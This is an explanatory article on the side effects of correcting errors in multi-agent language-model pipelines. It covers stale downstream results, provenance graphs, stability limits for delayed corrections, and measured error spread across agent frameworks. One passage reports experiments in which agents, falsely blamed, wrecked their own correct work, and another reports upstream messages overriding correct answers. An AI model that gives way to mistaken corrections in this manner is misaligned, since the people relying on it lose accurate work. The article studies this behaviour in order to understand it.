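# Side effects of correcting one agent's output in a multi-agent pipeline

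## What a correction changes in a pipeline of agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model (software that reads and writes text) chooses each next step and carries it out with tools, which may let it search files, query a database, send a message or make a payment. Developers often divide a job among several agents. A pipeline is a set of agents or models in which the output of some is the input of others. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), a study of how errors travel along such chains, describes a typical one in which a researcher passes its findings to an analyst, the analyst to a writer, and the writer to a reviewer. Each agent in that chain receives only its predecessor's text, without the source documents or any record of where a claim came from. Other pipelines branch and rejoin, so it helps to draw them as directed graphs, with an arrow from each agent to every agent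 that uses its output. If one agent uses another's output, directly or through agents in between, it is downstream of that agent, and the other is upstream of it.

A correction is any deliberate change meant to fix an agent's mistake, such as replacing a message, retracting a stored fact, swapping a component for a better one, or halting or restarting an agent. The corrector can be a person, a program or another agent. *MASIF* (2026), a scheme for labelling failures in multi-agent systems, distinguishes between an agent repairing its own output, a peer supplying a replacement, and a correction by the orchestrator, the agent that manages the others. A peer's replacement enters the work at one point and triggers no new overall plan, so it doesn't prompt agents further down to recheck work they have already finished. Some of the research relevant to corrections is about users who change their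 minds halfway through a job, which isn't strictly correcting an error but leaves outdated work behind in the same way.

Engineers have long studied a related problem, the cascading failure. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running large online services, defines it as a failure that "grows over time as a result of positive feedback", meaning that each breakdown makes the next more likely. In the chapter's example, one cluster of servers fails and its traffic moves to a second, whose load rises from 1,000 to 1,200 requests per second. The second cluster cannot handle the load and starts to crash, and its traffic then overloads others. The security organisation OWASP also applies the term to agents, and according to SC Media it means an initial defect that grows until it affects the whole system.

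Cascades ordinarily start with a fault, but a repair can also trigger one. The fault may have sat in the pipeline for weeks while everything around it ran smoothly, and the trouble starts when someone fixes it. Google's chapter ends with a similar warning that retrying failed requests, moving load away from unhealthy servers and killing unhealthy servers are all sensible measures, but each can raise the chance of a large outage.

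### An order total, corrected

Suppose a company handles purchase orders with five agents. Agent A reads the total and the delivery address from each invoice. On one invoice, it misreads a total of 1,900 dollars as 900. Agent B approves the order because a manager has to sign only for totals above 1,000 dollars. Agent C pays the supplier 900 dollars. Agent D adds this to the month's other orders, which came to 40,000 dollars, and reports spending of 40,900 dollars. Agent E picks the tax region from the address and doesn't use the amount.

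Someone then notices the misreading and changes 900 to 1,900. B's approval was wrong, because the order needed a manager's signature. C has sent the wrong sum, without approval from anyone authorized to give it. D's figure is 1,000 dollars too low. The correction doesn't affect E's tax region.

Rerunning B and D takes a little computing time, but C's payment may be harder to undo. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions by how far they can be reversed. Reading a file changes nothing in the outside world, and deleting a newly created file exactly undoes its creation. A booked ticket has no exact inverse, but the traveller can cancel it for a fee. This is a compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier one that can't be erased. The paper classes other actions, such as a settled financial transaction, as irreversible. Whether C's payment resembles the ticket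 or the settled transaction depends on whether the supplier will return the money. The company might instead let a manager sign late and have C pay the missing 1,000 dollars. The accounts would then be right, but the approval rule would still have failed. Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken an action of the ticket kind that conflicts with the new instructions, no algorithm can avoid the cost of offsetting it. This more or less follows from their definitions, but the practical point is sound, because even a more capable agent could not avoid that cost once the money had been sent.

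Change one number in the story. The true total is 950 dollars, and A has again read 900.

| Agent's result | What the agent did with 900 | Right result if the total is 1,900 | Right result if the total is 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, approval | approved | refer to a manager | approve |
| C, payment | sent 900 | hold until a manager signs | send 950 |
| D, month's spending | 40,900 | 41,900 | 40,950 |
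| E, tax region | chosen from the address | same region | same region |

B's decision now stands because 950 is under the limit, as 900 was, and a correction changes the decision only if it crosses the limit. C has underpaid by 50 dollars and can send the difference without asking anyone. D's figure still changes because it is a sum, which changes by the full amount of any correction.

The blast radius of a correction is everything downstream that changes, goes stale or has to be redone because of it. A stored result or finished step is stale if it is wrong given the corrected input. When the total is 1,900, the blast radius includes the approval, the payment and the monthly figure. When the total is 950, it includes the payment and the monthly figure, but includes the approval only if somebody has to rerun B to find out that its decision stands. The size of the blast radius therefore depends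 partly on how much the corrector knows about the agents' rules.

*Structure Before Intelligence* (2026), which concerns software that decides what automated scientific work may release, describes a similar test case. The testers swapped two labels in a table of measurements on gene-analysis programs, so that results for one setting appeared under another. Six further results depended on that table. All six passed the mandatory checks, which could not detect the swap, and one report named a best setting based on the swapped data. When an erratum with the correct table arrived, the software raised an issue against the table and all six results. Its fixed rule was to invalidate and recompute, where invalidating a downstream result means marking it as not to be used until someone has rechecked or redone it. Unlike C's payment, the report had not yet gone out.

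### Three sets of descendants

Identifying which results a correction affects requires a record of which results came from which inputs, known as a provenance graph. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives exact definitions of three sets that such a graph can help find. The definitions were written for a single agent's memory, in which later conclusions rest on earlier facts, and the paper leaves memory shared among several agents to future work. However, the definitions do not require one agent to have drawn all the conclusions, so they can be applied to a pipeline by treating each agent's output as a stored conclusion.

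Let *u* be the corrected item and *v* some later result. Let *F* be the rule that gives the right answer for *v* from the source facts. Let *X⁻* and *X⁺* be those facts just before and just after the correction, and let *y* be the answer the agent actually stored.

- The structural descendants of *u* are all results *v* that a path of arrows connects to *u*. They used the corrected item, directly or through other results.
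- The update-sensitive descendants are the structural descendants for which *F*(*X⁻*) ≠ *F*(*X⁺*). Their right answer changes.
- The stale results are the structural descendants for which *y* ≠ *F*(*X⁺*). What the agent stored disagrees with the right answer after the correction.

In the order example, the corrected item is the amount. B's approval, C's payment and D's monthly total are its structural descendants, whatever the true amount is. E's tax region is not a structural descendant, even though E is downstream of A, because E used the address and no arrow leads from the amount to E's result. A graph that recorded only which agents talk to each other would wrongly include it. All three structural descendants are update-sensitive if the true amount is 1,900, but only the payment and the monthly total are if it is 950.

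Rules with several inputs behave similarly. Chae and colleagues point out that if a conclusion requires at least two of four conditions, it holds as long as any two do, and the other two can change without affecting it. A sum, by contrast, depends on every input. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds that a result may have independent support. If a manager had approved the 1,900-dollar order on separate grounds, the approval would stand even without B's reasoning. For both reasons, the results that need attention can be much fewer than those a path can reach. In Chae and colleagues' memory tests, about a quarter of the structural descendants were stale.

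The update-sensitive and the stale results are the same if every agent gave the right answer for the input it received, because *y* then equals *F*(*X⁻*) and the two conditions in the definitions are equivalent. The results differ when an agent has made a mistake of its own.

Suppose that B mistakenly referred the 950-dollar order to a manager, although A had read it as 900, which is under the limit. The right answer is "approve" both before and after the correction, so B's result is not update-sensitive. But the result is stale, because B stored "refer", which is wrong. A repair procedure that reopened only results whose right answer had changed would miss it. For the 1,900-dollar order, the correction changes the right answer from "approve" to "refer". If B made the same mistake there, it had already stored "refer", so its result is update-sensitive but not stale. The two errors cancelled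 out, and rerunning B gains nothing. An earlier correction that was never carried through can have the same effect as a mistake by B, because it also leaves a stored answer that did not match its inputs to begin with.

The definitions assume that every result has a fixed rule *F*. That is reasonable for B's limit and D's sum. But if B were a language model asked whether an order "looks unusual", there would be no rule to check, and the corrector would have to run B again to learn whether the decision still stands. Even then, a different answer would prove little, because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

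### Five routes from a correction to harm

The simplest way for a correction to do harm is to fix an error without updating the results that depend on it. If A's figure is corrected to 1,900 but nobody reruns D, the monthly report goes out 1,000 dollars too low, and anyone who checks A finds nothing wrong. Wang and colleagues describe an assistant that notes that its user is free on Friday afternoon, concludes that a review at 3 pm is feasible, and is about to schedule it when the user mentions a flight that afternoon. The assistant strikes out the note but keeps the conclusion, because nothing has directly contradicted it, and books a meeting that the user cannot attend.

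A correction can also cause trouble when a downstream agent has adapted to the error. Suppose A had been dropping the leading digit for months, and someone had told B to add 1,000 dollars to A's figures, which turned the 900 back into 1,900. After the correction, B receives 1,900 and makes it 2,900. B's verdict on this order is still right because both figures are over the limit, but if C pays the sum that B passes on, C overpays by 1,000 dollars. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, suspect that language models in a pipeline adapt to one another's errors without being told to. When they added examples of correct behaviour to the prompt of the module most responsible for failures, results got worse with two of the three models they tried.

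A correction that comes late, or too strongly, can make the figure swing above and below the correct value. Suppose a checker adds the whole shortfall to A's figure in every round, but calculates it from the previous round's figure. Starting from 900, the figure goes to 1,900, which is right. The checker, still working from the old 900, adds another 1,000. The figure stays at 2,900 for a round, falls through 1,900 to 900, and the cycle repeats. If the checker added only half the shortfall each time, the swings would die away. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) works out how strong a correction can be, at a given delay, before it destabilises a simple network of agents.

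Recovering from the error can also cause new failures. If A has misread totals for half a year, the company may have to rerun B and D on tens of thousands of old orders while new ones keep arriving. The servers fall behind, requests time out, and the agents that sent them try again, which adds to the load. E may now fail too if it shares those servers, even though it never used an amount, so the damage can extend beyond the list of structural descendants. Cancelling the rerun may not help if the retries alone are enough to keep the servers overloaded. An overload that sustains itself after its trigger is gone is called a metastable failure. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) found that retries most often sustained the metastable failures it collected from cloud services.

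Finally, the correction may be wrong. Suppose the invoice did say 900 dollars, and a hurried employee changes A's figure to 1,900. B then withdraws a sound approval, and D makes a correct monthly total wrong. Agents do not reliably resist wrong corrections. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) falsely blamed agents that had finished a task correctly for problems elsewhere, and the agents damaged their own correct work in up to 60% of runs. Mistaken messages from upstream can also cause errors without any accusation. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), such messages overrode up to 32% of the answers that the downstream agent otherwise got right.

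### What each kind of evidence can show

These routes are supported by different kinds of evidence. The case for oscillation begins with a mathematical proof that the harm follows from stated assumptions. In Itkin's model, each agent's belief is a single number that changes by a fixed linear rule, and for that system the limit on the strength of a correction is exact. Itkin says plainly that the proof does not establish whether a group of language models behaves the same way. A test on 400 factual questions left open whether a longer delay makes errors swing more or less.

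Experiments can change one thing and hold the rest constant. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* fixed the downstream agent's evidence and varied only the upstream message, so the message is what changed the answers. The drawback is that the experimenters choose the tasks. Mao and colleagues designed theirs so that the agent could not settle the accusation with anything it could check, and the 60% comes from the worst of 14 models. That figure measures how easily agents give way, not how often the corrections they receive in ordinary use are mistaken.

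An experiment can also show harm but leave its cause uncertain. Yoon and Kim suggest that downstream modules had adapted to the faulty module's errors. They present this as a hypothesis because they tested only one pipeline on one retail benchmark, and measured adaptation with the same data they used to identify the faulty module. Their own results give some reason to doubt it. Rewriting the module's instructions or giving it a stronger model made almost no difference, while replacing its output with a correct one helped considerably in the two cases where they tried it. If downstream modules had come to depend on the errors, one would expect the correct output to disrupt them too.

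Tests of recovery software provide evidence about stale work and, to a lesser extent, overload. *REVISE* (2026) presents a system that traces which steps a revision affects, stops those, and keeps the rest. If its records of who used what are incomplete, it redoes more, up to a full restart. Tests of such a system can measure how much work it saves and whether any stale work gets through. But they treat the revision as correct, so they provide no evidence about the harm a mistaken correction does, even though a system that reliably spreads corrections will also spread wrong ones.

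Case reports are the main evidence that recovery work can prolong an outage. They cover full-scale systems with real customers, which no laboratory test can match, but readers cannot compare what happened with a second run in which the engineers acted differently. Public reports also vary in how much they disclose. Huang and colleagues had to judge which incidents qualified and flagged some as merely plausible, though they also reproduced several kinds of metastable failure in test applications. The lessons from these server and database failures apply to language-model agents only where the mechanism (a queue, a timeout, a retry) is the same. Reports on market crashes need similar care because the programs involved trade with one another and do not pass work down a line.

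A collection of incidents also can't show what share of repairs go wrong, because people seldom publish reports of repairs that work. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), by engineers at a large cloud provider, reports that automatic recovery mechanisms prevent or contain the vast majority of failures there.

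## Mathematical models of late and excessive correction

When someone raised the misread invoice total by 1,000 dollars, the month's spending also rose by 1,000 dollars. If agent D had reported the average of ten invoices instead, its figure would have risen by only 100 dollars. The simplest mathematical model of a pipeline labels each arrow with the fraction of a change in one agent's output that reappears in the next agent's.

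### Products along paths

Suppose an analyst's figure moves by 0.8 for every unit of change in a researcher's figure, and a writer's figure moves by 0.5 for every unit of change in the analyst's. If someone corrects the researcher's figure by 1, the writer's moves by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the writer also reads the researcher's figure directly and passes on 0.1 of any change in it, the writer's figure moves by 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. In any pipeline without loops, one agent's effect on another is the product of the fractions along each path between them, added up over all the paths.

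A correction shrinks quickly along a chain of links whose fractions are below 1. Ten links of 0.8 leave about a tenth of it. Parallel paths can amplify a correction. If an agent sends its output to two others that each pass on 0.6 of any change, and a fourth agent adds their results, the change leaves that stage 1.2 times as large as it entered. Five such stages in a row multiply it by about 2.5, although no single link amplifies it. Fractions can also be negative (a report of the remaining budget falls when spending rises), so two paths may cancel, and a correction can alter every intermediate result without changing the final one.

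Agent B's approval, which flips only when a correction crosses the 1,000-dollar limit, doesn't fit this model.

### When agents feed back into each other

Suppose two agents each adjust their figure by half of any change in the other's. Someone raises the first agent's figure by 1. The second agent's figure rises by 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the first, which adds 0.125 to the second, and so on. The first agent's figure ends up higher by 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 1.33, and the second's by 0.5 + 0.125 + … = 0.67. The loop makes the correction a third larger than the corrector intended. If each agent matched the other's changes in full, both figures would grow without limit.

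For larger networks, the fractions form a matrix *W*. The entries of *W*² add up the effects along all two-step paths, and the entries of *W*³ do the same for three-step paths. The total effect is *I* + *W* + *W*² + *W*³ + …, where *I* stands for the original change. This sum is finite exactly when the spectral radius of *W*, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which a change grows or shrinks per step in the long run. In the example it is 0.5. A loop of two agents can settle even if one amplifies changes, as long as the other damps them enough. Fractions of 2 and 0.3 give a spectral radius of about 0.77, so the loop settles. If the 0.3 rises to 0.6, the radius is about 1.10 and changes grow as they go around the loop.

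A pipeline without loops has a spectral radius of zero, whatever fraction of a change each agent passes on, because every path ends. If three agents in a row each triple a change, they multiply it by 27, but the spectral radius is still zero. The spectral radius therefore shows whether the effects of a correction die out, but gives little indication of how large they get first.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) applies the same condition to false claims, with a matrix based on how likely each agent is to adopt another's claim. Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, tried to measure the entries of an influence matrix, using three copies of one DeepSeek model that judged each other's answers. After 20 rounds of being judged by another agent, an agent's preferences among reasoning strategies had moved by 16% to 35% of their original size. These percentages measure how far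 an agent moved, not the fraction of a change it passed on, so it's unclear what multiplying them along a path would mean. Liu's matrix also sets each agent's influence on itself to 1, so the spectral radius can't fall below 1. Without those entries, the fully connected network that Liu classes as a cascade has a radius of about 0.4, well within the stable range under the usual condition.

### REPA: measuring what agents pass on

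*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) came closer to measuring the fractions themselves. Its method, Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA), runs the same question twice, and the only change is an error inserted in the second run. A separate language model, the observer, compares the runs and scores from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input differs and how much its output differs. It gives separate scores for factual errors, invented claims, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance.

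REPA then estimates two responses for each agent. The first relates differences in the upstream messages to the difference in what the agent receives, and the second relates the difference in what it receives to the difference in what it produces. Estimating the two separately distinguishes an agent that rejects errors from one that hardly receives them. If there were only one kind of error, each response would be a single number. An agent that took in 0.9 of an upstream difference and let half of that through would pass on 0.45 of the upstream difference. With four kinds of error, each response is a matrix, because an agent may turn a factual error into an irrelevant answer.

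REPA avoids the spectral-radius condition by treating every call to an agent as a separate point in the graph. Three rounds of exchange between two agents become a chain of six calls with no loop, so the sum over paths is always finite. To make a prediction, REPA measures the difference only where the error enters, then multiplies forward through the later calls. It cannot show whether an exchange of unlimited length would converge.

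Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six arrangements of agents, including a chain, a vote and a debate, with three Qwen models answering questions that require facts from several documents. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.83 to 0.85, where 1 means a perfect ordering. A simpler method, which related the inserted error directly to the final answer and ignored the agents in between, had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.58. So including the paths between agents helps predict which setups an error will disturb most.

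REPA was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, hardly better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26. Across ten subject areas, the average error ranged from 0.02 for questions about DNA to 0.49. In photosynthesis, REPA ordered the effects well, with a correlation of 0.82, but missed their size by 0.39 on average. Someone choosing between two corrections could perhaps use REPA to guess which would spread further, but not how far either would spread.

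Even the ordering may be less accurate than the correlation suggests. The observer's instructions included details of the inserted error that it was supposed to ignore, and its scores were used both to fit the model and to test it. Any bias common to the fitting and test scores would raise the correlation.

Another result in the same paper doesn't depend on those scores. When Yu and colleagues gave an error to every agent that read the shared input, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When they gave it to only one agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. This is roughly what we would expect if effects add up over paths, because an error given to every agent travels along more paths.

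All of these runs inserted errors. A linear model treats removing an error as the reverse of inserting it, but language models may not behave that way. An experiment by Yu and colleagues comes closest to testing corrections. They disabled agents, then restored the original instructions of the one whose work had declined most after accounting for the decline upstream. Accuracy rose from about 0.17 to 0.31, compared with 0.32 when every agent worked normally. Restoring the agent with the largest total decline helped less. The faults were easy to find, though, because a disabled agent produced only a placeholder.

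### A corrector that acts on old errors

A checker who watches a pipeline's output and keeps adjusting an earlier agent creates a feedback loop, even if the agents form a plain chain. The agents continue working while the checker reads a claim, looks up evidence and replies. Itkin's model, posted in June 2026 and heavily revised that September, describes what happens when each correction responds to an error several rounds old.

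Each agent holds a single number, such as an estimate of a quantity, and its error is the distance from the true value. A few agents know the truth and never move. The errors of all the others form a list *e*, which changes from round *t* to the next by the rule

*e*(*t*+1) = *e*(*t*) − η*L* *e*(*t*) − ηκ *e*(*t*−*d*) + η*g*

- *e*(*t*) is the current error, which carries over unless something changes it.
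- −η*L* *e*(*t*) moves each agent towards its neighbours. The matrix *L* records who influences whom, and η sets how far agents move in a round.
- −ηκ *e*(*t*−*d*) is the correction. It has strength κ and pushes against the error of *d* rounds ago.
- η*g* is the constant pull of faulty agents that stick to a wrong belief.

If influence is mutual, so that any agent who sways another is swayed equally in return, the errors can be split into patterns that evolve separately. Take two agents connected to each other and to one agent that knows the truth, with η = 0.1. When both are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, neither pulls on the other, and only the agent that knows the truth draws them back, by 10% a round. When they are wrong in opposite directions, they also pull each other towards the middle, and the error shrinks by 30% a round. Every pattern, in a network of any size,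 follows the same short equation:

*x*(*t*+1) = *a* *x*(*t*) − *b* *x*(*t*−*d*)

Here *a* is the fraction of the error that would remain after a round without the delayed correction (0.9 and 0.7 in the example), and *b* = ηκ is the strength of that correction. The pull of the faulty agents drops out because it affects where the errors settle but not whether they do.

### How strong a late correction can be

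For *a* between 0 and 1, the error dies out only if *b* stays below a limit that depends on the delay. With a delay of one round, the limit is 1. With two rounds, it is (√(*a*² + 4) − *a*)/2, or 0.71 for *a* = 0.7 and 0.65 for *a* = 0.9. The slowest pattern has the lowest limit, so *b* must stay below 0.65 for the two agents above. As *a* approaches 1 and the agents barely recover by themselves, the limit approaches 2 sin(π/(4*d* + 2)).

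| Delay in rounds | Limit on *b* as *a* approaches 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.15 |

For long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves the maximum safe correction strength. These limits long predate language-model agents. In *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, Matsunaga credits the limit for *a* = 1, in the equivalent form 2 cos(*d*π/(2*d* + 1)), to earlier work by Levin and a co-author and by Kuruklis. In *A note on asymptotic stability conditions for a three-term linear difference equation*, Čermák calls Kuruklis's theorem for general *a* famous.

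Let *a* = 1 and *d* = 2, and suppose the error has been 1 for some time. Each new error is then the last one minus *b* times the error two rounds before that.

| Round | Error with *b* = 0.3 | Error with *b* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −1.40 |
| 4 | −0.11 | −1.56 |
| 5 | −0.23 | −1.08 |
| 6 | −0.26 | 0.04 |
| 7 | −0.23 | 1.29 |
| 8 | −0.16 | 2.15 |
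| 9 | −0.08 | 2.12 |

The stronger correction looks better after one round, when it has removed 80% of the error. But the corrector hasn't seen that yet, so it subtracts 0.8 twice more, and by round 3 the agents are further from the truth than when they started, in the opposite direction. The error then peaks at −1.56, 2.15 and −3.20. With *b* = 0.3 the error also overshoots, but only to −0.26 and then to 0.06. The checker who kept adding the whole shortfall in the invoice example had *a* = 1, *d* = 1 and *b* = 1, which is exactly at the limit, so its swings neither grew nor faded.

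A very weak correction also works poorly if something keeps producing the error. Suppose *a* = 0.9 and a faulty agent adds 0.1 to the error every round. The error then settles at 0.1/(0.1 + *b*), which is 0.5 for *b* = 0.1 and 0.2 for *b* = 0.4. With a delay of two rounds, a *b* of 0.65 or more causes growing swings, so this kind of corrector can't hold the error below about 0.13. Reducing it further would require a faster check or a fix for the faulty agent.

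Messages between agents may also be delayed. If they arrive as late as the corrections do, the limit 2 sin(π/(4*d* + 2)) applies to the sum of the neighbours' pull and the correction, so the correction has to be smaller to stay within it. Itkin's first abstract described equal delays as the most unstable case, but the revised version no longer makes that a general claim.

### Where to put a few correctors

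Suppose a developer can give only a few agents access to verified evidence. Itkin scores a set of these correctors by giving each agent in turn a constant pull of 1 in the wrong direction, noting the error at which that agent settles, and adding up these errors. A simple procedure then picks the corrector that lowers the score most, keeps it, picks the best second one, and so on. It tends to pick agents that bridge separate groups or sit at the centre of one.

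The theorem behind the procedure guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest reduction that the same number of correctors could achieve. The guarantee holds because each added corrector helps less when others are already in place, which limits the harm from poor early choices. However, it covers only the reduction in error, so much more error can remain than under the best placement. If the best placement would cut the score from 10 to 1, the procedure might cut it only to 4.3.

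The procedure may do far better in practice than its guarantee, but so may random placement. In a calculation in the June version, with three groups of five agents joined by bridges and eight correctors to place, the procedure cut the score from 9.1 to 2.3. Random placement cut it to 2.5 on average, and choosing the agents with the most connections cut it to 2.9.

The guarantee doesn't cover the mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight, or the fluctuations that random disturbances cause when corrections arrive late. Because the score doesn't include the delay, a placement can score well and still oscillate if the corrections are too strong, although extra correctors raise the slowest pattern's limit in the model. Itkin has not tried the procedure on language models.

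### Tests with language models

Itkin's main experiment put eight numerical questions to groups of agents, with three runs for each question and setting. A program outside the agents knew the true value. Each round it took the agent's current estimate, subtracted half of the error from an earlier round, and showed the agent the result as a suggestion. With a strength of 0.5, the theory predicts that errors should die out if the program uses the latest estimate, for which the limit is 2, and swing increasingly if it uses one five rounds older, for which the limit is 0.28. (The first version gave these lags as one and six rounds because of an indexing mistake.)

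The errors varied more at the longer lag in all six models tested, and in five the difference remained statistically significant after adjustment for testing six models. In those five, 96% to 100% of runs at the longer lag overshot the truth, meaning the estimates were clearly too high at one time and too low at another. At most 4% of runs overshot at the shorter lag. In the sixth model, Mistral-Nemo, 58% overshot at the longer lag.

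The difference is large, but it is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The comparison over all runs was exploratory. The original plan was to count only runs in which the estimates moved by more than a set amount, and under that rule two of the five models had no short-lag runs left to compare. More seriously, the agents were prompted to follow the suggestions and their peers and to use no knowledge of their own, so they were mostly carrying out an equation supplied by the program. The experiment shows that language models can relay a late correction faithfully enough for it to overshoot, but not that a checker's ordinary comments would have the same effect. The 22 recorded states per run are also too few to distinguish lasting oscillation from swings that would eventually fade.

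A larger study in September 2026 used 400 factual questions. Three agents discussed each question with four others that always gave wrong answers, while a verifier responded either to the latest answers or to those from five rounds earlier. Itkin tested whether the share of wrong answers fluctuated more with the longer lag. But the agents often declined to answer, and these abstentions could not be classed as right or wrong. Depending on how they are counted, the change in fluctuation could be anywhere from −0.21 to 0.21 on one set of 200 questions and from −0.14 to 0.13 on the other, so even its direction is unknown.

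The plain error rates from the same study are more informative. On the first set, agents gave wrong answers 11.8% of the time with immediate verification and 11.1% with a five-round delay. On the second, both rates were about 7.8%. The delay evidently had little effect on average accuracy, though it may have affected the fluctuations.

The June abstract went further, claiming that checking factual answers against evidence eliminates the oscillation, on the grounds that an answer can't be more correct than the truth and so can't overshoot it. The revision withdraws this claim and gives a counterexample. In it, the error can't fall below zero, faulty agents add 1 to it each round, and the corrector subtracts the previous round's error, up to a maximum of 2. Starting from zero, the error cycles through 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 forever.

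### Late correction outside the model

Agents can also overcorrect when nobody gives them an equation to follow. In the Beer Game, a classroom supply-chain exercise from the 1960s, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next one up the chain. Each order corrects a stock level and takes effect about two weeks later. Human players tend to forget what they have already ordered and order again, much as the corrector in the table subtracted 0.8 three times for one error. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which language models made the same mistake.

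Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, had language models play all four roles. Even with identical customer demand, the spread of orders between runs grew from the retailer up to the factory, and could also grow from week to week. They attribute the growth over time to delayed feedback. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut total costs by 70%. A simple budget that stopped agents from overreacting with huge orders, which amounts to a cap on the strength of each correction, also helped a great deal. The best setup had costs up to 80% lower than teams of students did, so capable agents can evidently avoid wild swings despite the delay.

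Another remedy is to wait for one change to take effect before allowing the next. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, ran two controllers on a working 5G test system with simulated radio links. One controller gave a group of users more capacity whenever their connection became slow. The other cut total capacity whenever some of it stood idle, which slowed the connection again. Either worked well alone, but together they repeatedly raised and lowered the shared capacity. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang then added a gatekeeper that blocked any change to a setting until the last change had had time to affect the measurements. It also rejected trivial changes and gave some requests priority. The swings shrank from 8.4 to 0.4 units of capacity, out of 51, but the group's connection became no faster.

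Waiting would also fix the problem with the stronger corrector in the table. If it acted once every three rounds, it would cut the error from 1 to 0.2, observe the new value, and then cut it to 0.04. The 5G experiment is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it, because the two controllers used simple fixed rules and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang did not vary the delay. The swings also did not return in two of the five repetitions when the load rose a second time.

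### Where real pipelines break the assumptions

Itkin's limits apply only if doubling an error doubles the response to it. An agent that ignores small corrections and fully adopts large ones has no single value of *b*. Itkin also simulated a corrector whose push levels off for large errors, and sustained swings began close to the predicted strength. This suggests that the limits remain roughly accurate under one mild departure from linearity, although the simulation still represented agents as numbers.

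Mutual influence fits a pipeline less well. The analyst reads the researcher's text but the researcher never sees the analyst's, so the errors don't in general split into the separate patterns that the limits depend on. One-way influence can also let an error grow before it fades. Suppose two agents each keep half of their own error from round to round, and the second also adds twice the first one's error. If the first starts with an error of 1 and the second with none, the second's error runs 0, 2, 2, 1.5, 1 and then dies away. The system is stable by the spectral-radius test, but for two rounds the second agent's error is twice the largest error the first ever had. If the second agent makes a payment in round 1, its later recovery won't reverse that payment.

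The model assumes that the corrector is late but always aims at the right value. Consistently aiming at a wrong value would not affect stability. With *a* = 1 and a safe *b*, the agents would settle on that value as reliably as on the right one. The next section covers how often real correctors are wrong.

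## How errors spread between agents and how often revisions are wrong

By the time someone notices an error, other agents may have copied it, calculated with it or written it into a report. The agent that revises it may also replace it with another wrong value. Researchers have measured how far errors spread by planting them in working pipelines and by reading records of failed runs.

### A false notice in six frameworks

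Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested six widely used frameworks for building multi-agent systems by planting one false statement in the first agent's standing instructions. The statement was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They counted the agents whose output repeated or relied on the notice, excluding any that explicitly rejected it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the error, even where some agents were assigned to review or test the work.

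In chains, the error passed from one agent to the next. In frameworks where a manager assigns the work, it spread to the workers as soon as the manager adopted it. In the two frameworks with a manager, an error that started with the manager reached every agent, while one that started with a worker reached 16% of agents in one framework and 10% in the other.

Xie and colleagues fitted a formula to this growth. In each round, an agent without the error has a probability β of picking it up from each upstream agent that has it. With *k* such upstream agents, the probability of picking it up is 1 − (1 − β)*ᵏ*. Where all agents talked to one another, the fitted β was 0.37, so the chance of adopting the error in a given round was 37% with one source and 75% with three. In a chain, β was 0.92. The formula also includes δ, the probability that an agent drops the error in a given round. Its fitted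 values ranged from 0 to 0.025, so agents almost never abandoned the error unprompted.

Agents are unusually likely to trust an error in their standing instructions, though. When Xie and colleagues sent a bare false claim as an ordinary message instead, it hardly ever reached the final product in most settings, but in one it did in 47% of runs. An outdated line in a project's shared instructions would resemble the test with standing instructions, while a mistake in one agent's message would resemble the test with ordinary messages.

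They also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. When they intervened at step 2, 4 or 6, the error had already affected 1.0, 2.9 or 3.9 rounds of output, respectively. But these counts mostly reflect how long the error had been there, and they don't show whether the later interventions were less likely to work.

### From a figure to a sentence

The main experiment in *The Hallucination Snowball* tested whether errors become harder to spot as agents rework them. It used questions about company filings, so every figure had a known true value. A program altered 346 figures in the researcher agent's output, shifting dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two detectors then checked each agent's output. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without seeing the source, and a program compared the figures in the text with reference figures.

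| Agent | Form of the error | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by number matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | raw fact | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | derived figure | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | narrative | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | approved conclusion ("invisible") | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The paper illustrates the four forms with Boeing's cost of goods sold. The true figure is 63.1 billion dollars, but the researcher reports 71.2 billion. Anyone with the filing can easily check that number. The analyst then turns it into an 8.3% rise on the previous year. This percentage isn't in the filing, so a checker has to find the previous year's figure and redo the calculation. If the previous year's figure was right, costs had fallen by about 4%. The writer attributes the rise to supply-chain disruptions, which gives readers a reason to believe it. The text is internally consistent, and the reviewer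 can't check anything more than that without the filing.

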